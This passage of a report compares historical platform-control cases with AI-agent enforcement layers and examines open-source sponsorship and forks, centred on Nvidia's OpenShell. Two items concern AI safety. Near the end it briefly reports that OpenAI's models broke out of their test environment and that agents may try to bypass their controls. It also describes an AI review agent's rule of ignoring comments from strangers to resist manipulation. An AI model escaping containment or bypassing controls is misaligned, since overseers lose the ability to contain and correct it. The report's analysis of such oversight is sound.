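But Kubernetes could run Docker's containers too, so a customer could choose it without rebuilding any programs. By 2017 GeekWire was describing Kubernetes as the de facto standard and adoption of Swarm as tepid. Rancher Labs, which had supported several orchestrators equally, switched to Kubernetes. VMware, whose main business was virtual machines, also backed Kubernetes. Microsoft had promoted its container service partly for its choice of orchestrators, but later renamed it to put a K for Kubernetes in the initials.

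Docker conceded on 17 October 2017 and announced that its own products would support Kubernetes. It also promised to keep supporting Swarm, according to ServerWatch's *Why Docker Swarm Remains, Even as Kubernetes Adoption Grows* (2017), so Swarm customers did not have to switch immediately.

Bundling therefore failed to protect Swarm. This fits Carlton and Waldman's finding that a tie has little effect when customers can add a rival's product to the bundle.

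Kubernetes and Mesos both belonged to foundations, but Mesos lost, so foundation ownership alone can't explain the success of Kubernetes. Kubernetes also had Google's reputation for running very large systems and the support of nearly every major cloud company. Moving Kubernetes to a foundation probably made these companies more willing to support it, because few would have wanted to depend on a project that a competitor owned. We can't tell from this case how much difference the move made.

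Google had good commercial reasons to give Kubernetes away. It sold less cloud computing than AWS, and software that ran on every cloud made it easier for AWS's customers to leave. This fits Katz and Shapiro's model, in which smaller firms favour compatibility. Google could also charge customers for hosting Kubernetes and still sell them its own identity and network services. It followed the same pattern in 2026, when it donated Agent Substrate and gVisor but not Agent Gateway.

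### Linux Security Modules: one hook for several engines

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls every program's access to files, memory and the network, so it is a natural place for a reference monitor. In 2001 the Linux kernel mostly let the owner of each file decide who could use it. That year the US National Security Agency (NSA) presented its own stricter system, Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), to the kernel's developers. In SELinux, central rules also bind file owners.

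SELinux had competitors, each of which required its own changes to the kernel. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, accepted that the kernel needed better access control but did not want to choose among them. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan et al., 2002) reports that he asked instead for a common interface that any of them could use. Linux Journal's *Using the Kernel Security Module Interface* describes the result of the discussion as a consensus. Torvalds wanted the interface to be simple, efficient, and general enough that changing the security model would only require loading a different module.

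The interface consists of hooks, which are points in the kernel's code where it pauses and calls a security module to check whether an operation is allowed. For example, when a program tries to open the retailer's refund handbook, the kernel finds the file, checks for errors and applies the ordinary permissions. If these allow access, the hook passes the module details of the program, the file and the requested operation. The module applies its own rules to allow or deny the request, and the kernel then opens the file or returns an error.

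The hook runs just before the kernel uses the file. Some earlier security products checked requests as they entered the kernel, so a malicious program had a short time after the check to swap one file for another. An agent gateway can have the same weakness if it approves a refund based on one version of an order and the refund tool then reads another.

This design divided control among several parties. The kernel's developers decided where to put the hooks and what information to pass through them. Each security project wrote its own engine, and the administrator of each machine chose a module and its rules. Because all the code was open, nobody could withdraw it from existing users.

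Linux 2.6, released in December 2003, included both the hooks and SELinux, but it did not make SELinux the only choice for good. *MP 4*, a University of Illinois programming assignment, lists AppArmor and several other modules that the kernel's developers later accepted. OpenShell uses one of the newer modules, Landlock, to limit an agent's access to files. Nvidia could therefore build part of its agent sandbox on an interface that rival security projects had agreed on more than twenty years earlier.

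The agreement had drawbacks. To keep the interface simple, Wright and colleagues let a module refuse requests that the kernel would allow, but gave it only limited ability to allow requests that the kernel would refuse. Some security projects had wanted to replace the ordinary permissions. Moving all of the kernel's access decisions into modules would have made this possible, but the designers expected such a large change to introduce security bugs.

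They also left auditing out of the main design, because the kernel's developers were less convinced that Linux needed it. A module could log its own decisions, but the kernel never called it for requests that had already failed the ordinary checks. The module's log alone would therefore miss some refused attempts, including some an investigator might want to see. Similarly, a policy engine that receives only the requests its gateway forwards cannot log the others.

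Running two modules together was also difficult. No general method exists for combining arbitrary security policies, so the first module loaded made the final decision and controlled whether any others were consulted. Later versions of Linux relaxed this limit, so Landlock can work alongside SELinux or AppArmor. A module that loaded late also needed a way to handle files that were already open. The easiest option was to leave them outside its control, which falls short of complete mediation.

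The hooks slowed the computer slightly. Wright and colleagues measured almost no effect on the time needed to compile the Linux kernel, but a web server accepted about 5 percent fewer connections on one processor and 7 percent fewer on two. Without the network hooks, the loss was only 1 to 2 percent. With SELinux loaded, the server accepted about 16 percent fewer connections on one processor and 21 percent fewer on two, so most of the slowdown came from SELinux's own checks. Administrators who wanted to avoid it could choose a lighter module.

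Companies building agent gateways could copy this arrangement by letting each gateway consult any policy engine. AuthZEN already defines a suitable request format. But Torvalds controlled the kernel without selling any of the competing security systems, so he had no reason to favour one. AWS, Google and Microsoft each sell a gateway together with their own way of deciding requests, and no neutral party can make them open their gateways to other policy engines.

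### Secure Boot: the key that most PCs trust

Malicious software that starts before the operating system can hide from every security program that starts later. Secure Boot, introduced in 2011, addresses this by checking the digital signature of start-up software before Windows loads, according to Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026). The firmware, which is software the manufacturer builds into the PC, performs the check.

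The firmware keeps one list of signatures it trusts and another of software it must refuse even if the signature is valid. A PC accepts changes to these lists only if someone with an authorised key has signed them. Manufacturers install Microsoft's certificates in nearly all PCs because they sell those PCs with Windows. Microsoft also signs start-up software for other companies, including distributors of Linux.

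Microsoft's role is useful even to its competitors. A small Linux distributor needs only one signature from Microsoft to reach almost every PC. Without a shared key, it would have to persuade each manufacturer to trust it. When someone finds a dangerous flaw in signed software, Microsoft can also block that software on millions of PCs. But the distributor depends on the approval of a competitor, which can withdraw it.

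Whether owners could escape this dependence varied by processor. Microsoft's certification rules for Windows 8, from 2012, required makers of Intel and AMD PCs to let owners switch Secure Boot off or enrol their own keys. A company could therefore sign its own version of Linux, or remove Microsoft's certificates and trust only its own keys. The same rules forbade both options on devices with Arm processors.

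The owner of a Surface RT, Microsoft's first Arm tablet, could therefore run only software that Microsoft had approved. When Microsoft ended updates for the tablet's operating system in January 2023, the owner of an Intel PC of the same age could switch to Linux, but the tablet's owner had no authorised way to install it. Both devices used the same underlying technology, and the difference came from one line in a certification rule. Microsoft could change such rules later, as it did with Windows 10, when it let PC makers decide whether to include the off switch.

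A buyer of a DPU that signs attestations could ask for the right to enrol its own keys. Without that right, the buyer may be unable to approve its own repaired version of the card's software, even if the licence allows it to change the code.

### What happened when the 2011 certificates expired

The original certificates had expiry dates, so Microsoft had to replace them on a very large number of PCs during 2026. Microsoft (2026) gave the dates in an online Q&A in May and called them hard deadlines.

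| Certificate from 2011 | Expired in 2026 | What Microsoft used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange key | 24 June | Approving changes to the lists of trusted and forbidden software |
| UEFI certificate | 27 June | Signing start-up software from other companies |
| Windows production certificate | 19 October | Signing Windows' own start-up software |

PCs without the new certificates would still start and work normally, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). However, Windows Latest's *Microsoft reveals how to verify Windows 11's Secure Boot update* (2026) explains that these PCs can't receive new entries for their list of forbidden software. These entries matter because of attacks such as BlackLotus, malware that got past Secure Boot by using an old Windows start-up program with a genuine signature and a known flaw. A PC with an outdated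 list would still trust the next signed program found to have such a flaw.

Microsoft expected most devices to receive the new certificates automatically, but some PCs first needed a firmware update from their manufacturer. Older machines whose manufacturers no longer supplied firmware were at particular risk of missing the certificates. In July, Microsoft blocked the certificate update on some Windows 11 PCs because it was failing on certain devices, according to *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins, 2026).

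Under Microsoft's support policy, PCs running Windows 10 without paid or extended updates would not receive the new Secure Boot certificates, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026*. A customer could therefore lose part of a hardware protection because their software was too old.

By 24 October all the 2011 certificates had expired. Maldonado (2026) reports in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that PCs without the replacements still started but no longer received security patches for the start-up process. Judging how well the replacement went would also require a count of the PCs that missed it. Microsoft had only forecast, in February, that most would update automatically.

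Microsoft chose to keep computers running with weaker protection. Vendors will face the same choice when the keys used to sign an agent's attestations need replacing. If a gateway stops accepting attestations signed with an expired key, the retailer's refunds stop and staff notice at once. If it keeps accepting them, refunds continue, but the retailer may not realise that its protection is weaker. The retailer should find out before the key expires which option its vendor has chosen.

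A company that enrolled its own Secure Boot keys could sign its own list of forbidden software, but it would have to learn about each new flaw and update every PC itself. Many companies would do this less reliably than Microsoft.

### Windows kernel access: rivals inside Microsoft's operating system

Security programs need to monitor other software, and on Windows many do this with a driver that runs inside the kernel. Microsoft controls the kernel and decides which interfaces it offers. It also sells security software, so rival vendors have long depended on a competitor for access.

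Before Windows Vista went on sale in January 2007, McAfee and Symantec complained that Microsoft had locked it down to help its own product, Windows Live OneCare, according to *Microsoft opens Vista code to security firms*, a news report copied to the Geeks to Go web forum. Microsoft responded by releasing interfaces that, among other things, let rivals replace its security alerts with their own.

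The issue returned in 2009, when Microsoft was trying to settle competition cases with the European Commission. The cases mainly concerned web browsers, server software and office programs, according to *European Commission Publishes IT Milestones* (2009) by Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that advised other companies in the dispute. In October, in response to feedback from security vendors, Microsoft (2009) announced that it would also disclose certain interfaces used by its own security products.

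The final undertaking, which Microsoft (2009) gave on 16 December, covers this in a single paragraph. Microsoft promises to document any Windows interfaces that its own security products call and to make them available to rival security products. If publishing an interface would create a security risk, Microsoft can instead share it with security vendors under a free licence on fair terms. The paragraph does not mention the kernel. Microsoft could end the undertaking after ten years, from December 2019, by giving a year's notice.

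These commitments gave rivals the same access as Microsoft's own product, not a fixed level of access. Rivals could use any kernel interface that Microsoft's product used, but if Microsoft moved its product out of the kernel, the paragraph would not oblige it to keep kernel access open to anyone else.

The Internet Governance Project's *Mandated Interoperability & Cybersecurity* (2024) credits Microsoft's opening of the kernel with creating a thriving market. By 2024 that market was worth nearly $15 billion a year, and CrowdStrike, which entered it in 2011, had won about 20 percent of it. The paper dates the launch of Vista to 2009, which merges two separate episodes.

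On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike's driver had tried to read memory outside its assigned area, according to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024). Windows closes an ordinary program that makes this mistake, but the whole computer stops when a kernel driver makes it. By Microsoft's count, fewer than 1 percent of Windows machines crashed, but many belonged to large organisations. The Internet Governance Project puts the damage at about $5 billion.

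Microsoft confirmed CrowdStrike's diagnosis with free tools and noted that any customer with a record of the crash could repeat the analysis. Customers could do so because the failure had happened on their own computers.

### Were the 2009 commitments to blame?

Soon after the outage, Microsoft pointed to its 2009 agreement to give other security companies the same access to Windows that it has. *Microsoft blames Europe for Windows access that allowed CrowdStrike meltdown* took this to imply that the outage would not have happened without that access.

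The Commission disagreed. Its spokesperson said that the outage had not been confined to the EU and that Microsoft had raised no security concerns with the Commission before or after the outage (Table.Media, *Microsoft mishap*, 2024). In September the Commission added that Microsoft was free to adapt its security infrastructure to new threats (Crofts and Hirst, *Antitrust law is no impediment to Microsoft's IT security, EU Commission says*, 2024).

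The text of the undertaking supports the Commission's position. Microsoft could have built a safer interface outside the kernel, moved its own security product to it and offered rivals the same terms. It could also have given notice to end the undertaking years before the outage. The undertaking also did not require CrowdStrike to send its faulty update to so many customers at once.

Microsoft still has a point, because its commitments ruled out the quickest fix, which was to shut rivals out of the kernel while keeping its own product inside. Doing so before a safer interface existed would have broken the promise of equal access, and building that interface took Microsoft more than two years even after the outage had made the need obvious. The quickest fix would also have left Microsoft as the only company able to protect Windows from inside the kernel.

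The Internet Governance Project concludes more broadly that opening a platform makes market entry easier but sacrifices some security. How much security is lost depends on how the owner opens the platform. An interface outside the kernel can admit the same suppliers with less risk than kernel access, which let one supplier's mistake stop the whole machine.

### Microsoft's replacement for kernel access

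Microsoft met security vendors in September 2024 to discuss changes. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced two of them the following June. Security companies in its partner programme would have to release updates gradually and monitor them for problems. They would also get an early version of a platform that let security products run outside the kernel, like ordinary applications.

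The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), Windows itself now collects information about files, programs and system settings and passes it to security products, which can block anything they flag as dangerous. Windows can recover if a product causes problems during start-up.

Eight vendors have announced products that will use the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos planned theirs for the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI for the first half of 2027. Microsoft, the eighth, planned a preview of Defender for early 2027, so its rivals don't have to wait for Microsoft's own product to come out first.

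But *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) points out that the move is only partial. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" its customers' existing kernel-level protection, which suggests that it doesn't intend to give that protection up soon.

Its caution is understandable, because the new platform lets Microsoft choose which events Windows reports, while a company with its own kernel driver can choose what to watch. A rival that wants to detect a new kind of attack may have to ask Microsoft for another type of event. Rivals would be even worse off if Microsoft someday closed the kernel to them but let Defender stay. Even equal access may not keep them in business. In *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates*, one Microsoft reseller told CRN that good enough Microsoft tools could reduce the need for other companies' products.

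Security companies that connect to Google's Agent Gateway or build on Nvidia's DOCA are in a similar position. Silverfort can refuse an agent's request only if Google's gateway sends it the request, and a watchdog on BlueField can inspect only what Nvidia's interfaces expose. Based on the Windows undertaking, such partners could usefully seek access to every interface that the vendor's own security product uses, for as long as the product uses it.

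### How closely the cases resemble agent enforcement

| | Kubernetes | Linux Security Modules | Secure Boot | Windows kernel access | Hosted agent gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can customers run their own changed copy? | Yes | Yes | Only if they can enrol keys or switch it off | No | No |
| Does the owner compete with companies that rely on it? | No single owner since 2015 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
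| Who runs it from day to day? | The customer or a host it chooses | The customer | The customer, on its own PC | The customer, on its own PC | The vendor |
| Who has the first copy of the records? | Whoever runs it | The customer | The customer | The customer or its security company | The vendor |

OpenShell, an open project led by a single company, most resembles Kubernetes before Google transferred it to a foundation in 2015. The two companies' motives are less alike. Google was behind in cloud computing and gained when customers could move freely between providers, while Nvidia leads in AI chips and has less to gain from that freedom. Nvidia might still give OpenShell to a foundation if doing so led to faster adoption of agents and more chip sales.

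Sentry is closer to Secure Boot, because both tie a security check to hardware and to keys that a vendor controls. But Sentry is easier to avoid. Almost every PC comes with Microsoft's certificates, while companies can run agents on servers without Nvidia's DPU and still have software protection.

Like Microsoft with the Windows kernel, AWS and Google sell their own security products and also decide what rivals can see through their hosted gateways. This is the most important similarity, but Microsoft had a far stronger hold on desktop computing than any one company has on agents. Customers choosing a platform for their first agents can still compare several, which limits what a vendor can demand from security partners at the start. That limit weakens as customers find it harder to switch platforms.

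None of the four cases matches a hosted gateway, where the vendor both runs the system and keeps the records. Customers whose computers crashed in 2024 had the evidence on their own machines and could check Microsoft's explanation, but a hosted gateway would leave the retailer dependent on the vendor's records. The cases therefore offer better evidence about access and compatibility than about whether a vendor would reveal its own mistakes.

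AI agents also differ from the systems protected in the earlier cases because they can try to bypass their controls without an outside attacker, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of their test environment. Containers don't try to bypass their orchestrator, and an ordinary PC doesn't try to defeat Secure Boot unless an attacker is using it. Customers therefore have a stronger reason than in the earlier contests to value a well-tested engine and fast repairs, even from a vendor that is hard to leave.

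These four cases are not enough to estimate how often vendors abuse their control or open their systems. All four are famous, partly because they affected so many people. Shapiro and Varian remark that few people remember the failures of Philips's digital compact cassette and Sony's MiniDisc, and many failed security products have surely been forgotten too. Estimating a rate would require a list of all the comparable layers that companies released in some period, including those that disappeared unnoticed and those whose owners never gave anyone a reason to complain.

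## Project records: what happens to open-source software with one sponsor

Anyone can look up who changed an open-source project's code and when, and with some work can usually find out who employed them. These records are especially useful for judging single-sponsor projects, in which one company controls the code, the name and the direction of the software. OpenShell was a single-sponsor project until 10 November 2026, when Nvidia gave it to the CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. Older projects give some idea of what customers gain from such a donation and what sponsors do when they keep control.

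### What a licence grants and what the sponsor keeps

An open-source licence includes the right to fork the software, which means copying the code and developing it as a separate project under different management. If OpenShell's developers stopped repairing it, the retailer could pay an engineer to repair its own copy or join other companies in a fork.

However, the licence doesn't include the trademark, so a fork needs a new name and has to build its own reputation. The licence also doesn't give anyone merge rights, the authority to decide which changes enter the main version. The retailer could write a repair for OpenShell, but if the people with merge rights rejected it, the retailer would have to add it again to every new release. A sponsor can also decide when to publish releases, how long to support old ones, whether to sell a hosted version and which products to certify as compatible.

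Red Hat's *A guide to open source project governance models* (2020) describes governance as the rules and customs that determine who gets to do what in a project. Small projects often leave them unwritten. GitHub's *Minimum Viable Governance* (2021) warns that volunteers tend to put off questions such as who owns the trademark until a dispute forces them to answer, while large companies' lawyers can spend months negotiating them.

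A sponsor may also be able to release later versions under a more restrictive licence. Many sponsors prepare for this by asking outside developers to sign a contributor licence agreement (CLA). Some CLAs transfer the copyright in a contribution to the sponsor, and others let the sponsor republish it under any terms. With a Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), the developer instead adds a line to each change certifying that they have the right to submit it under the project's licence, and the sponsor receives no more rights than anyone else.

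How much a DCO protects users depends on the licence. Some licences, such as the GPL, require changed versions to stay under the same terms, so a sponsor without a CLA would need permission from every developer whose code it wanted to relicense. The Apache and BSD licences let anyone release their own later versions on different terms if they keep the original notices. OpenShell has an Apache licence and a DCO, so the DCO alone would not have stopped Nvidia from restricting later versions.

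### Three licence changes and three forks

*The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) reports that vendors moved about 18 projects from open-source to more restrictive licences between 2018 and 2024. It examines three cases in which other companies responded by forking the project. Foster works for CHAOSS, a project that measures the health of open-source communities.

| | Elasticsearch | Terraform | Redis |
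|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Searches large collections of data | Sets up servers and networks from written instructions | Keeps frequently used data in memory |
| Sponsor | Elastic | HashiCorp | Redis |
| Licence change | 3 February 2021 | 10 August 2023 | 20 March 2024 |
| Fork | OpenSearch, 68 days later | OpenTofu, 15 to 26 days later | Valkey, 8 days later |
| Who paid most of the fork's developers | Amazon | Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr | Amazon, Huawei and other users of Redis |
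| Return to an open licence | 29 August 2024 | None by March 2026 | 1 May 2025 |

All three sponsors complained that other companies were profiting from their software without doing a fair share of the work. Elastic complained about Amazon, which sold Elasticsearch as a cloud service. Amazon built OpenSearch from a version still under the old licence and owned the project for more than three years. In September 2024 it transferred OpenSearch to a new OpenSearch Software Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation (2024), the non-profit to which the CNCF also belongs.

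Terraform's users first tried to persuade HashiCorp to change its mind. By the time of the fork, more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals had signed a public manifesto. But Foster found only 11 organisations whose staff contributed regularly to OpenTofu in its first year, and employees of one of them, Spacelift, wrote more than half of the new lines. A long list of supporters, such as Nvidia's list of companies adopting OpenShell, is therefore weak evidence of how many would help maintain the software in a crisis.

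Redis announced in 2018 that its main software would always remain under the BSD licence, but it changed the licence six years later. Many of its outside developers worked for companies that depended on the software, and most of them moved to Valkey.

After a fork is announced, users still have to wait for a version they can safely run. OpenSearch and OpenTofu each published a first stable version about five months after the licence change, while Valkey took less than a month. Valkey had an advantage because it started with people who already knew the code.

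Users of all three products could keep their existing version under its original licence, but to keep getting fixes they had to accept the new licence or move to the fork. Most ordinary companies could accept the new terms, because the restrictions mainly targeted businesses selling competing services. If the retailer used Terraform to set up its own servers, its lawyers would have had to read the new terms, but its engineers could have carried on working. A company selling Terraform as a service had a much stronger reason to leave.

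Moving to a fork is easiest at the beginning, when the two versions are almost identical. Foster cites earlier research which found that a fork and its original usually develop with little or no contact between them. A customer that waits a few years may have to rewrite anything that relies on features the fork lacks.

Elastic and Redis later made a partial return to open licensing. Both added the AGPL, an open-source licence that requires anyone offering a changed version over a network to publish the changes, but kept their restrictive licences as alternatives. Elastic did this after three and a half years and Redis after just over one. By then the forks had their own developers and users.

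It's unclear whether the original licence changes helped the sponsors. Foster cites an analysis by Stephens, of the research firm RedMonk, that found no evidence that relicensing had affected vendors' financial results. A sponsor considering the same step today has more reason to expect a fork, but investors may still push for the change.

### Who wrote the code before and after

To find out who did the work, Foster collected each project's commits, the sets of changes that developers add to the code. Foster identified developers' employers from their GitHub profiles and email addresses, then filled many of the gaps by searching LinkedIn or asking people in the projects. This takes so long that the study covers only regular contributors, meaning people with at least ten commits in a period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five for the other projects.

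| Project and period | Regular contributors employed by the sponsor | Other regular contributors | Share of all commits by the sponsor's regulars | Share of all added lines by the sponsor's regulars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, year before the change | 67 | 3 | 92% | 96% |
| Elasticsearch, year after | 65 | 2 | 91% | 96% |
| OpenSearch, first year | 7 | 2 | 34% | 80% |
| OpenSearch, last year under Amazon | 40 | 6 | 49% | 63% |
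| Terraform, year before the change | 21 | 2 | 82% | 93% |
| Terraform, year after | 24 | 2 | 91% | 90% |
| Redis, year before the change | 6 | 12 | 28% | 80% |
| Redis, six months after | 7 | 0 | 74% | 75% |

Elastic and HashiCorp had few outside developers, so their licence changes barely affected who worked on their products. Redis lost all 12 of its regular outside contributors after its licence change. In the year before the change, they had made 54 percent of its commits, nearly twice as many as Redis's own staff.

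The figures for added lines differ because a few very large changes inflated the total for Redis's employees. Valkey's line counts have the same problem. Google's staff added 41 percent of the new lines in Valkey's first six months, but most of these came from two formatting changes. Amazon contributed the most commits.

Foster's conclusion that OpenSearch became less dependent on Amazon over time also depends on the choice of measure. Amazon's share of added lines fell from 80 to 63 percent, but its share of commits rose from 34 to 49 percent. The number of regular outside contributors grew from two to six, although one employee of the software company Aiven wrote about three-quarters of the lines they added. OpenSearch was more open to outsiders than Elasticsearch, but it still depended on Amazon when Amazon gave it away.

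Valkey began with a much wider group of contributors. In its first full year, it had 52 regular contributors from 13 companies, 22 of whom had worked on Redis before (Foster, 2026, *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*, conference talk). OpenTofu had 31 people from 11 organisations in its first year, none of whom had contributed to Terraform. A company can therefore help maintain a fork without having worked on the original, though a stable version may take longer.

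Valkey and OpenTofu both started in the Linux Foundation and had more varied contributors than OpenSearch, but this doesn't prove that the foundation attracted them. Several companies created each of these forks together, while Amazon created OpenSearch alone, so Valkey and OpenTofu would probably have had more varied contributors anyway. OpenSearch's later transfer to the foundation is a better test because researchers can compare the same project before and after, but the transfer was only two months old when Foster's paper appeared.

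The three cases also make forks look more common than they are. Foster found only two other lasting forks among the recent licence changes, both caused by the same decisions at Elastic and HashiCorp. The total is five lasting forks from about 18 projects. MongoDB, a database whose licence change in 2018 started the recent wave, had none. Users of an enforcement layer have the right to fork it, but they can't count on anyone with enough money choosing to do so.

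### Control without changing the licence

Sponsors have found other ways to make open-source software less open. Foster's talk describes how Perforce, which owns the server-management tool Puppet, moved Puppet's development and releases out of public view without changing the licence. Users responded by creating a fork called OpenVox. After buying VMware, Broadcom began charging for ready-to-run versions of popular programs that VMware's Bitnami business had given away.

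Linkerd, which manages and protects the traffic between a company's programs, is a closer warning for OpenShell's users because it belongs to the CNCF. Its sponsor, Buoyant, put the stable releases behind a paywall. Anyone could still read the code and build a version from it. But testing may be worth more than the code in a security product, and a company that wanted a tested release had to pay Buoyant or do the testing itself.

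Foundation membership can keep a project's name and official code out of one company's hands, but it doesn't oblige a sponsor to keep paying developers or publishing free releases. Foster recommends also checking whether a project's leaders come from several organisations and whether it has enough contributors to survive losing some of them.

### Open Policy Agent, Cedar and Istio

Open Policy Agent (OPA), the engine that OpenShell and Sentry use, has already lost its original sponsor. The company Styra created OPA and gave it to the CNCF in 2018, and it reached the foundation's highest level, "graduated", in 2021. In August 2025 its founders announced they were leaving Styra for Apple with several colleagues. The engine stayed in the CNCF under the same licence, and the founders said they would release several of Styra's commercial products as open-source software.

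A retailer that used only OPA's free engine didn't have to do anything. Customers who relied on Styra's products and support had more reason to worry, because Apple uses OPA but doesn't sell support for it. Apple has reason to keep the engine working for its own use, but little reason to build features for a retailer's refund desk.

AWS handed Cedar to the CNCF in late 2025, two years after publishing its code. Cedar entered at the "Sandbox" level, which the foundation describes on its website as meant for experimental projects not yet widely tested in production. AWS already used Cedar in commercial services, so the description suits its new shared governance better than its software.

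AWS still runs the agent service around Cedar. Dogwood, the companion language for rules about earlier actions, did not move to the foundation. A retailer that wrote all its refund rules in Cedar would therefore depend less on AWS for its rule language than one that also used Dogwood, but both would depend on AWS's gateway.

Google took much longer to give up control of Istio, a competitor to Linkerd that manages traffic between programs. Google, IBM and Lyft introduced Istio in 2017, and IBM expected it to go to the CNCF. In 2020 Google instead gave the trademark to the Open Usage Commons, a new organisation it had helped to create, and IBM publicly objected. A few weeks later the project changed its steering committee's rules so that no single company could control the vote. Google didn't propose moving Istio to the CNCF until 2022, and the foundation accepted it that September.

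Istio's code was under an Apache licence throughout those five years, so IBM could have forked it at any time. But a fork would have divided the project's users and developers, and IBM preferred to argue over who should own the name and govern the original. Istio became widely used while the argument continued, so a sponsor's delay doesn't necessarily stop customers from adopting a project. It does leave their suppliers building on a project whose name someone else controls.

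### OpenShell before and after the donation

Nvidia took eight months to donate OpenShell to the CNCF, while Google took five years to donate Istio. Nvidia announced in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026) that the organisations building OpenShell into their products would govern it. On the same day, the CNCF welcomed OpenShell as a Sandbox project, the same level as Cedar (CNCF, 2026).

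OpenShell's early records show a project that Nvidia controlled. A snapshot of Nvidia's code repository from late March 2026 lists an Apache licence, a Developer Certificate of Origin, instructions for contributors and a file naming the "code owners" responsible for different parts of the software. It doesn't list a governance file setting out how contributors could become maintainers or settle disputes. Nvidia was still calling OpenShell "alpha" software at the time, suitable for one developer in one environment.

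Nvidia's *gator-gate*, a set of instructions from the repository, explains who could approve changes. A person had maintainer authority if they belonged to Nvidia's team of OpenShell maintainers, appeared in the list of code owners or had permission to write to the repository. The instructions refer to a repository in Nvidia's GitHub account, so they probably describe the arrangement before the donation. Nvidia owned that account, so it could grant or remove all these rights.

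The instructions are for an AI agent that screens proposed changes before a human maintainer sees them. It checks that a proposal fits the project, that its author has signed the DCO and, if the author is unknown, that someone has vouched for them. It then reviews the code, monitors the automated tests and asks a maintainer for approval. By default, the agent ignores comments from anyone except the proposal's author and the maintainers. This rule protects the agent from strangers trying to manipulate it, but it also makes the choice of maintainers more important, because an outside security expert who spotted a flaw would need the author or a maintainer to take up the point.

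Barkley's announcement links to a separate GitHub account named after OpenShell. The CNCF also requires the projects it accepts to transfer their trademarks to the Linux Foundation, so Nvidia should no longer be able to withdraw the name. These changes reduce Nvidia's control, but if most of the experienced maintainers are Nvidia employees, the company will still have the most influence over how OpenShell develops.

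Barkley reports that hundreds of organisations have used OpenShell and that it has received "tens of thousands of contributions". The announcement doesn't break these down by employer or define a contribution, which on GitHub can be anything from a new feature to a comment. To find the share of work from outside Nvidia, a researcher could repeat Foster's method of counting everyone with at least five commits and looking up where they work. A result like Redis's before 2024 would suggest that others could take over the project quickly, while one like Terraform's would mean they had to learn the code first.

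Red Hat, which is building OpenShell into its AI platform, describes itself as a "key contributor" to the project. It has long maintained software it doesn't own, and its customers would expect it to keep OpenShell working, so it would be a natural leader of a fork if one became necessary. Google is also working with Nvidia to make OpenShell run with Agent Substrate, which gives a second large company a practical interest in the project.

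Besides the donation, there is other evidence that Nvidia is willing to share its software. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA puts GPU orchestration in community hands* reported in March that the company was handing over software that helps Kubernetes assign work to graphics chips. Kelly (2026), in *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia*, presents the OpenShell donation as part of a long-running commitment to open source.

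In March, the Futurum analyst Ashley wanted to see sustained investment in a community around OpenShell. The donation makes that easier, but the Sandbox label means the project is still at an early stage. To reach the CNCF's next level, "incubating", OpenShell would need successful use in production and a healthy pool of contributors. Its progress through these levels is one public sign customers can use to judge whether it is becoming less dependent on Nvidia.

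### What the new alliances govern

Two other organisations with similar names work on the security or openness of AI agents, but neither runs OpenShell. One is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia formed after the attack on Hugging Face and moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September 2026. The Stack reports that its members include Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, joined at the time of the move, and Goodtech's *NVIDIA confie son alliance de sécurité IA à la Linux Foundation* (2026) put the total at more than 120 organisations. Membership lets Canonical take part in the alliance's discussions, but does not give it the right to merge code into OpenShell.

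Nvidia's early contributions to the Open Secure AI Alliance included NOOA, a framework that makes agents easier to test and audit, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the alliance's description of a secure agent system covers policy, identity, enforcement, isolation and recovery. The alliance also wants defences to keep working when a customer changes its model or vendor.

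Members can choose whether to follow these goals. Microsoft can belong to the alliance and still run Agent 365 as it likes, and nothing in the alliance's published work requires Nvidia to make Sentry run on another company's hardware. The alliance's proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses and turn repeated failures into tests and sample policies. If members adopt it, SAFE could help customers write better rules, but it would not determine who runs the engine that enforces them.

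The Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025 as a neutral home for open technology used by AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Linux Foundation Says New Organization Brings Open Governance to Agentic AI*. The new foundation looks after MCP, the common format for connecting agents to tools. Neutral control of MCP makes it less likely that one vendor will change the format to shut out rival gateways. But MCP only describes the refund tool and carries the request to it. The retailer's gateway and policy engine still determine whether John's agent may pay the customer.

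### Why a fork can't replace a chip

Every fork began with a copy of the original code. OpenShell can be forked the same way, but Sentry can't, because it needs Nvidia's BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU). Nvidia's donation to the CNCF covered OpenShell, but not Sentry or the DPU.

If Red Hat and several other companies fell out with Nvidia and forked OpenShell, their version could still restrict an agent's files and network connections on any suitable server. They could also write a program to check whether the agent's software had changed, as Sentry does, but copying the code would not give them a separate processor to run that program on.

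The companies could keep using BlueField, but they would depend on Nvidia's DOCA software to access its functions. Or they could use another manufacturer's DPU, but they would have to rewrite the program for it, and their customers would have to buy new cards and install them in every server. OpenTofu's developers could start work on Terraform's code within weeks, but designing a new chip usually takes years and costs far more than paying the few dozen developers who maintained each fork in Foster's study.

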